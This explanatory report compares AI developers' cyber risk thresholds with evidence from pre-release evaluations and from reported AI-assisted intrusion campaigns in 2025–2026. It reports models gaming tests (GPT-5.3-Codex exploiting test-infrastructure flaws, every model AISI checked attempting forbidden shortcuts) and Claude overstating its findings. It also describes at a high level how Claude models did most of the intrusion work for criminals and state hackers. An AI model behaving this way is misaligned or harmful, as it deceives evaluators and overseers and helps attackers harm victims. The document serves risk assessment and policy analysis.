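# Misuse incidents and pre-release tests as evidence for AI cyber risk thresholds

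## Cyber risk thresholds and the two kinds of evidence behind them

A cyber risk threshold is a level of hacking ability, set in advance, at which the developer of an AI model commits to adding stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that match safeguards to model capabilities. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer can use tests run before release and evidence of how criminals and state hackers use its models afterwards. In 2025, these two kinds of evidence began to suggest different levels of danger.

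METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a published policy. The AI company Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic tied each level of capability to a set of protections and promised to pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. Anthropic has loosened the link between capability levels and protections. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the recommendations unilaterally.

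OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how risk thresholds work. OpenAI first writes a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. From the threat model, the company derives capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, and it tests new models against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified them.

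Stealing data from a dozen companies is a serious crime, but it falls far short of that definition of severe harm. OpenAI uses a lower threshold for legal compliance. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

### Terms, and the stages of an intrusion

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than without it, so it depends on what the attacker is assumed to have otherwise. Developers do not all use the same baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Amazon uses "other publicly available research or tools", according to *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large developers. A new model that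 only matches its rivals could show considerable uplift on Google's baseline and perhaps none on Amazon's.

A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. It lets a model that would otherwise only produce text run a program, read the result and choose the next step. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date defences and active monitoring.

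An intrusion has several stages. Attackers choose a target, study it, find a weak point and get in. They then extend their access to other machines or accounts, locate what they came for, and steal it, lock it or disrupt the systems that depend on it, usually while trying to stay unnoticed. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, and an attack is "end-to-end" when the model carries out all of it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually get stuck, because a model that removes a bottleneck helps attackers more than one that speeds up work they could already do.

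### What the thresholds say

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and a model can reach each in two ways. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The Critical threshold is much more demanding. A model reaches it if, "without human intervention", it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits. It also reaches it if it can plan "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish when a person supplies only the overall goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promises changes to the framework, but in September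 the company was still applying the Critical threshold from the 2025 version.

Google has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. That tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risks of automated AI research and misalignment, but not cyber risks.

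Microsoft and Meta each take another approach, according to wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected. Microsoft grades models from Low to Critical by whom they help. At High, a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone of low to medium skill in mounting highly disruptive or destructive attacks. At Critical, it helps either a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities or a well-resourced expert develop "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. The first is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected to best-practice standards. The second is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. A third concerns fraud and scams. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled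 person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

The differences are easier to see when the wordings are broken into their conditions.

| Threshold | Novelty | Autonomy | Defended target | Scale or severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Not stated | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations only | Removes limits on scaling |
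| OpenAI Critical | Zero-days, or novel strategies | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal | Hardened in both cases | "Many" critical systems, for zero-days |
| Google Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Added expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft High | Zero-days as an example only | Not required | Critical infrastructure as an example only | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
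| Microsoft Critical | Novel strategies, for expert users | Not required | Hardened, for expert users | Major vulnerabilities, for low-skilled users |
| Meta, first outcome | Not stated | Fully automated, end to end | Best-practice protection | One corporate-scale network |
| Meta, second outcome | Zero-days | Automated discovery and exploitation | Well-secured current software | Popular software |
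| Amazon | New, high-value vulnerabilities | Automated exploitation | Not stated | Not stated |

Unlike the other developers, Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). The policy's table of capability thresholds covers known types of chemical and biological weapon, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and uses separate documents for risks defined by statute. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how Anthropic assesses and mitigates cyber offence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) covered its publication in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum still lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, about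 enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, but that wording is not in version 3.4. Anthropic does apply cyber safeguards, but its main policy doesn't define a level of cyber capability that a test score or an incident could show a model has reached.

Even where a threshold exists, its position is uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave each developer to judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that the industry has little agreement on what counts as best-practice security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also criticised the emphasis on automation, because a model might make human hackers far more productive well before it could replace them.

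OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, paraphrases Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a looser condition than "without human intervention". A model whose operator sets the direction and checks in twice a day would meet the looser condition but arguably not the stricter one.

Thresholds can be worded more exactly. The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, included a cyber tier that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories could run that test and compare results. However, the tier's usefulness depends on how well the challenges represent real attacks, and METR did not present the template as its view of an ideal framework.

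Suppose a skilled group uses a model in a scaffold to carry out most stages of intrusions into a dozen organisations. The group relies on known methods, and its members approve a few important steps. The case does not meet Amazon's threshold or Meta's second outcome, because the attackers need no new flaw. Whether it meets Meta's first outcome depends on how well the victims had defended themselves. Microsoft's High level fits awkwardly because it concerns attackers of low to medium skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that most frameworks contain little about expert, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. Under Google's wording, the question is whether the total expected damage is severe.

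OpenAI's High threshold comes closest, because it concerns automation and scale. Yet the approvals make it debatable whether the operation was automated end to end, and the victims may not have been "reasonably hardened". OpenAI's governance framework has three cyber tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, covers material technical help to active operations that use known methods, and its examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". So even a fairly large real campaign may not indicate a model above the lowest tier. The classification depends on whether the model was assisting the attackers or doing their work, which can't be determined from the number of victims or the success of a break-in.

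### Tests before release, misuse after it

The first kind of evidence is the pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a model's abilities run before release. Testers may give a model security puzzles with known solutions, real software flaws in a closed environment, or an emulated network to attack. They know what the task was and can repeat it on the next model without harming anyone. But a score also reflects elicitation, the effort testers make through tools, instructions and retries to bring out a model's full ability. Attackers may try harder, or later build better scaffolding (the software around the model). OpenAI therefore treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real misuse. It also cautions that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Google tries to anticipate later users by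 testing models with the kind of scaffolding and computing power they are likely to have. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, so that a model does not cross a main threshold unnoticed between two assessments.

The second kind of evidence comes from misuse reports, in which developers or security firms publish accounts of malicious use they detected. These cases involve real attackers, with their own scaffolds and patience, and victims with whatever defences they already had. One well-documented campaign can show that a model can do something testers had not managed to get out of it. However, this evidence arrives after release and includes only what somebody noticed. It also lacks a comparison group of the same attackers working without the model, so it is weaker evidence of uplift than it may seem.

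Both companies consider this second kind of evidence. Google may review monitoring data from released models when it assesses capabilities, and it considers the frequency and severity of past incidents when it decides whether safeguards are strong enough. Many attempts at misuse call for stronger safeguards, while few attempts can justify weaker ones. OpenAI calls past deployment experience an important source of information about existing risks, but warns that new kinds of severe harm may need safeguards before anyone has suffered them. On that view, a lack of past incidents is only weak evidence of safety. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is less of a concern because small-scale abuse will probably happen, and be discovered, before large-scale abuse does. This argument is strongest for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can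 withdraw them, and much weaker for models that anyone can download.

The evidence from pre-release tests and from misuse incidents diverged over about eighteen months. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe cyber risks. That August its GPT-5 model scored 27% on an exercise made up of security puzzles, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In the second half of 2025 developers reported real intrusion campaigns in which AI carried out most of the tasks. By November a newer OpenAI model had scored 76% on the exercise, and in December the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August 2026 that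 the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it. The scores are for OpenAI's models, while the campaigns also involved other companies' models, so the incidents do not clearly contradict the tests.

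## What cyber tests measure before release

OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76% was on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. These are the least realistic tests in common use. Developers and outside testers also run benchmarks built from real software flaws, let models attack emulated networks, ask security experts to assess a model, and compare people working with and without AI. The more realistic tests take longer and cost more, so there are fewer results from them.

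### Security puzzles

OpenAI describes its puzzle test in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's risks and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model works on an isolated computer with common security tools installed. An in-house expert sorts the puzzles, all publicly available, by whether they require high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge, and OpenAI now reports only the professional level. Each puzzle must require chaining at least two steps, and copying a textbook example must not be enough to solve it. OpenAI runs every puzzle 16 times and reports pass@12, which counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

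The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and averages the results of five or ten attempts at each. A model that solves a task half the time therefore gets half credit, whereas OpenAI's scoring would almost certainly give it full credit.

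AISI has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its first cyber tests were questions put to a chatbot. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in the spring of 2024 and that none completed an expert-level task before April 2025. By the time it was published, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

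OpenAI's series is shorter and rises faster. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, scored the 76% in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). GPT-5-Codex came between GPT-5 and that model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports a significant improvement for GPT-5-Codex but gives no figure. GPT-5.2-Codex set a new high in December, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex only matched it in February 2026.

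Unlike a real attacker, someone solving a puzzle knows that a solution exists. OpenAI acknowledges that its puzzles test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". The puzzles don't test planning a campaign, deceiving people or adapting when a defender reacts, and they lack the disorder of real data and systems. A high score is therefore good evidence of a model's technical skill but weak evidence that it could run an operation.

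### Real flaws in a closed environment

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of real flaws in free and open-source web applications, all publicly known and catalogued under CVE numbers. OpenAI gives the model a running application and a general description of the task, but not the source code or a description of the flaw, so the model has to find the flaw itself and exploit it.

OpenAI averages three attempts at each task to measure consistency. An attacker whose tools often fail spends more on each success and gives defenders more chances to notice. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Technical problems limited OpenAI to 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. With 102 attempts in total, the gap between the two models is about three successes, too few to show that the newer model is better.

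OpenAI's experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward to find. The company also cautions that web applications are a narrow part of the problem, since flaws in operating systems matter more widely to attackers. Every task in the benchmark contains a flaw that somebody has already found and exploited, but a real target may have none that the model can find and exploit.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. It is contaminated when a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions, so a success may reflect memory. Contamination is hard to rule out for OpenAI's puzzles and CVE-Bench because both consist of public material. Withholding the description of a flaw does not help if the training data included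 information about it.

A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may explain part of the gap, and the newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to the model's performance on recent flaws.

AISI's own narrow tasks became saturated. AISI converts scores into a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

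By May 2026, however, Mythos Preview was completing the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert more than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI could still calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models comparable over time, but results under it understate what they can do. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the remaining task every time.

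### Emulated networks

A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-stage attack. In OpenAI's version, the model receives an abstract goal and must plan the attack, find weaknesses and combine them. OpenAI introduced the test in April 2025 with two scenarios and had fifteen by February 2026. The model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds.

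OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives results for GPT-5 on four scenarios, and by that measure the model failed all four. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight it attempted. On the enlarged February set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 60% of scenarios, its successor GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53%, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80%, so results improved less steadily from one release to the next than the puzzle scores did. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, including one of the few with anything like an active defence, which temporarily locks the attacker out after too many alerts.

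A model can also pass a test in a way the testers did not plan. In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited an oversight in OpenAI's test infrastructure. After OpenAI fixed it, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. OpenAI considered the behaviour realistic, and real attackers do not care whether a route was intended, but a mistake in a test setup may have no counterpart in a company's network. AISI found that all five models it checked for cheating tried forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its goal before they count a success.

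OpenAI considers its range much more realistic than the puzzles, but notes that the scenarios do not represent a hardened target. They also lack the clutter of a network in daily use, so the best route is easier to spot. Because all three tests have limits, OpenAI treats excellent results on them as necessary but not sufficient for its High threshold.

AISI's ranges are longer. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Models usually get ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI counts the steps completed as well as full solutions, so it can see progress before any model finishes. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished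 in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Neither range had active defenders, and the tests did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker already had access to, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

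AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to get closer to that question. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

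This is the strongest range result so far, but AISI listed many caveats. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the emulation, and had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The test shows that these models can find their own way through a fairly well-built network from a favourable starting position, but not whether they could do so unnoticed.

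### Assessment by outside experts

Developers also hire specialists to assess a model. Irregular, a security company, tests models on attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection. It then judges what the results would mean for a real attacker. In Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model could take up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and the testers told it to continue if it gave up early. Irregular ran each challenge several times and averaged the results.

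In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. Irregular judged that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws and 53% on avoiding detection. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, although it had passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, which also tests such attacks. Tests of broadly the same ability can therefore produce very different results depending on their difficulty.

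Irregular has since moved to testing on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that even GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top tier. Testing on real products avoids some of the simplifications of an emulated network, and specialists can notice what a pass rate doesn't show, such as a model failing for a trivial reason. But their conclusions are harder to reproduce than a score, because another team might judge the same results differently.

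### Trials with people

Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, which none of these tests does. In an early example, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 of its own employees to test its Llama 3 405B model. Half were experts in attacking systems, and half were technical staff without that background. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the model as well. Meta recorded how many of four stages each person completed, and how quickly.

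Everyone in that study worked without the model first, so practice, tiredness or an easier second challenge could look like an effect of the model. An hour is also much shorter than a real intrusion.

RAND, a research organisation, avoided the problem of order in its trial by randomly assigning people to separate groups. AISI commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps people with little hacking skill. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants attempted challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools and half without. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

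The participants with AI did not do statistically significantly better than those without it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, recall that participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, but the result does not establish that AI had no effect. The harder challenges were also poorly suited to detecting a modest benefit, because hardly anyone could solve them with or without AI.

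In the same June 2026 paper, Sperisen and colleagues compared humans with AI agents, which carry out the work themselves, and concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise. The earlier trial had ended only three months before that. It still shows what novices could do with the AI tools of 2025, but it provides little evidence about novices who can hand the whole task to an agent, and none about skilled groups, whom it did not study.

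### Effort and the lower bound

The same model can look stronger or weaker depending on how much effort testers put into elicitation. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a feature called compaction, which lets it keep working after it has filled its working memory. OpenAI let the model fill that memory up to ten times and named its ability to keep going on long tasks as a main cause of its higher cyber scores. Irregular, which had too little time to make full use of compaction, found the model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so.

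Compaction may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks also differed. METR tried compaction on its own tests of the model and saw no significant gain. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still recommended that the company keep making sure outside testers bring out a model's full abilities.

Differences in scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. In Irregular's February tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, scored 100% on network attacks, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%. GPT-5.2 Thinking ran in Irregular's own scaffold and GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's, so the result may reflect the scaffolds as much as the models.

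Test results also depend on the budget for running the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and it expects a larger budget would have produced better results. This helps explain why OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound. A model that has completed a task once has shown it can do it, and a later user with more money or a skilled person to steer the model may get further. Thesis9 reports that AISI likewise called its results for Zero Energy "a floor, not a ceiling".

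The lower bound applies to ability under the conditions of the test. A model that scores 90% on CVE-Bench might break into fewer than half of real web applications. Contamination and easy targets raise a score above what the model would achieve in practice, while weak elicitation lowers it. These errors may not cancel out, and testers rarely know how large either is.

### Attempts and small samples

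A test score can depend as much on the number of attempts allowed as on the model. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing 12 times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts is therefore about 72%. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains less from repeated attempts.

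If the model had the same 10% chance on every task, its score would depend heavily on the method of counting.

| Test | What counts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | 72% |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | Average of three attempts | 10% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | At least one success in 16 attempts | 81% |
| AISI's puzzles | Average of five or ten attempts | 10% |
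| AISI's ranges | Full solutions, usually out of ten attempts | 1 in 10 |

Which count is more useful depends on the attacker. A criminal who can try hundreds of companies can tolerate a 10% success rate, particularly if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, but a spy with one chance against a closely watched target needs a higher one. OpenAI's thresholds concern both scale and hardened targets, which is a good reason to report both counts.

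A model that fails all 34 tasks in a benchmark, with one attempt at each, could still have a true success rate well above zero. At a true rate of 5%, it would fail all 34 about 17% of the time, and at 9%, about 4% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above roughly 9%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives approximately the same limit. An attacker with a 9% success rate and a thousand similar targets would break into about 90 of them.

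The bound also holds only for tasks like those in the test. If all 34 tasks involve web applications, it doesn't apply to tasks that involve flaws in operating systems or deceiving a company's staff.

Many of the published results rest on far fewer trials. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all six of Irregular's hard challenges, but if those six are typical, it might still solve up to about 39% of such challenges. Mythos Preview fully solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are stronger evidence and rule out a true rate below about 78%, though only for that network, starting point and budget.

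### What a pass and a failure establish

One success shows that a model can do a particular task in a particular setting, as long as it did not remember the answer or take a shortcut that exists only in the test. Testers need many attempts to show that the model can do the task reliably, and a target with comparable defences and people monitoring it to show that the model could do it against a real organisation. No test described here had a security team working against the model. A pass also does not show uplift, because the attackers in question might have managed the task without the model.

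A failure establishes less than a success because it has many possible causes. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused the task, used a poor scaffold or failed at an irrelevant step. A failure is most informative when the testers have tried hard, the task is easier than the real version and the model fails because it lacks the skill. It is then reasonable to conclude that the model could not complete the real version by itself. It may still help a person who can take over where it gets stuck, which is part of why models with modest scores could be used in serious campaigns.

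Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April 2026 after getting stuck in the office-computing part of the network, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version, also called Mythos Preview, completed the range the following month.

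## Reported intrusion campaigns that used AI, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, when scores on OpenAI's security puzzles were still low, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to break into organisations and extort them. Over the next fifteen months, Anthropic and Google reported further campaigns in which AI did much of the work. Most of the public evidence about each campaign comes from the company that found it, and the companies count targets, victims and the AI's share of the work differently.

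### Extortion, August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) attributes an extortion operation to one criminal using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for weak systems, supported the break-ins as they happened, extracted and sorted data, and drafted ransom notes based on each victim's finances. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than lock victims out of their systems, which is the usual ransomware method.

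In the extortion operation, the criminal set the aim and gave Claude written preferences about how to work. Anthropic reported that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, when comparing the operation with a more automated case, Anthropic said people were "very much still in the loop". Both descriptions may be accurate, since a person can direct an operation and leave many decisions to a model. But they show how much a judgement about autonomy depends on the case used for comparison.

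The stolen material included medical, financial and government records. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not say how much was paid in ransoms. Its use of "potentially" leaves it unclear how many of the 17 organisations suffered a full break-in. Anthropic described no serious setback for the criminal before it banned the accounts. It illustrated the case with simulated examples instead of the original material, so outsiders could not check how much Claude had done.

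### Espionage, November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it disclosed on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

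Human operators chose the targets. Claude then did most of the work at every later stage: it studied the targets, found and exploited weaknesses, collected credentials, moved through networks, and extracted and sorted data. The operators approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to move further into networks, and the final choice of what data to take. In its web summary of the report, Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

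Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but it published no formula. In one of its two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times go with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people contributed about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples. The estimate therefore either measures something other than time or includes work that needed more human attention.

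The figure also covers only tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the scaffold around Claude, which was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. That is a better indication of uplift than the percentage, but it comes from only one investigator.

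The attackers gained access to some valuable targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic found signs that they had passed lasting access on to other teams. But Claude often overstated what it had found, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all of its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The volume of activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts over the following ten days.

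If "a handful" means about five, the attackers succeeded against roughly one target in six. The chance of success against any one target was modest, but the overall result might satisfy an intelligence service that wants access to several large organisations.

### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. It wrote that the way of working it had described in November 2025 had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

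The intrusions all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and noted that their safeguards greatly limit harmful cyber work. The campaigns therefore show that attackers can cause considerable harm with weaker models, but not what they could do with a model like Mythos Preview.

The most extensive case was a Russian-linked espionage campaign. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage and with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, military and diplomatic bodies, and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, from listing targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI carried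 out parts of the intrusions under the group's direction. A person made each targeting decision, and people otherwise intervened mainly to refine the automated workflows.

The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It stole the software development kit for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Security products detected some of its malware, a setback that would once have delayed a group like this considerably. Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now recover from such setbacks faster than defenders can create them. Microsoft had described part of the operation in July 2026, which gives some outside support for the existence of the campaign, but not for Anthropic's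 account of what AI did in it.

Anthropic disrupted several clusters of hackers whom it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let their holder act as a logged-in user, for more than 40 corporate tenants (companies' separate areas within a cloud service). This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

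Other affiliates worked at a similar pace. One went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another case, the attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it on a public website to press the company to pay.

The affiliates typically gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, and they often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. People remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. The affiliates also made mistakes, and one exposed the address of his own server and several of his credentials. Some of their successes may be exaggerated. The only evidence that they could control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes is the attackers' own word.

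Three further cases in the same report show how varied the attackers had become.

- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations and ran automated research into software flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. AI continued some of the research while the group was away, but people took a direct part in the intrusions and concentrated on victims inside China.
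- A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and got into at least 14 of them. AI agents studied the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The activist published some of the stolen personal data.
- A Russian-speaking extortionist used AI to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach it failed.

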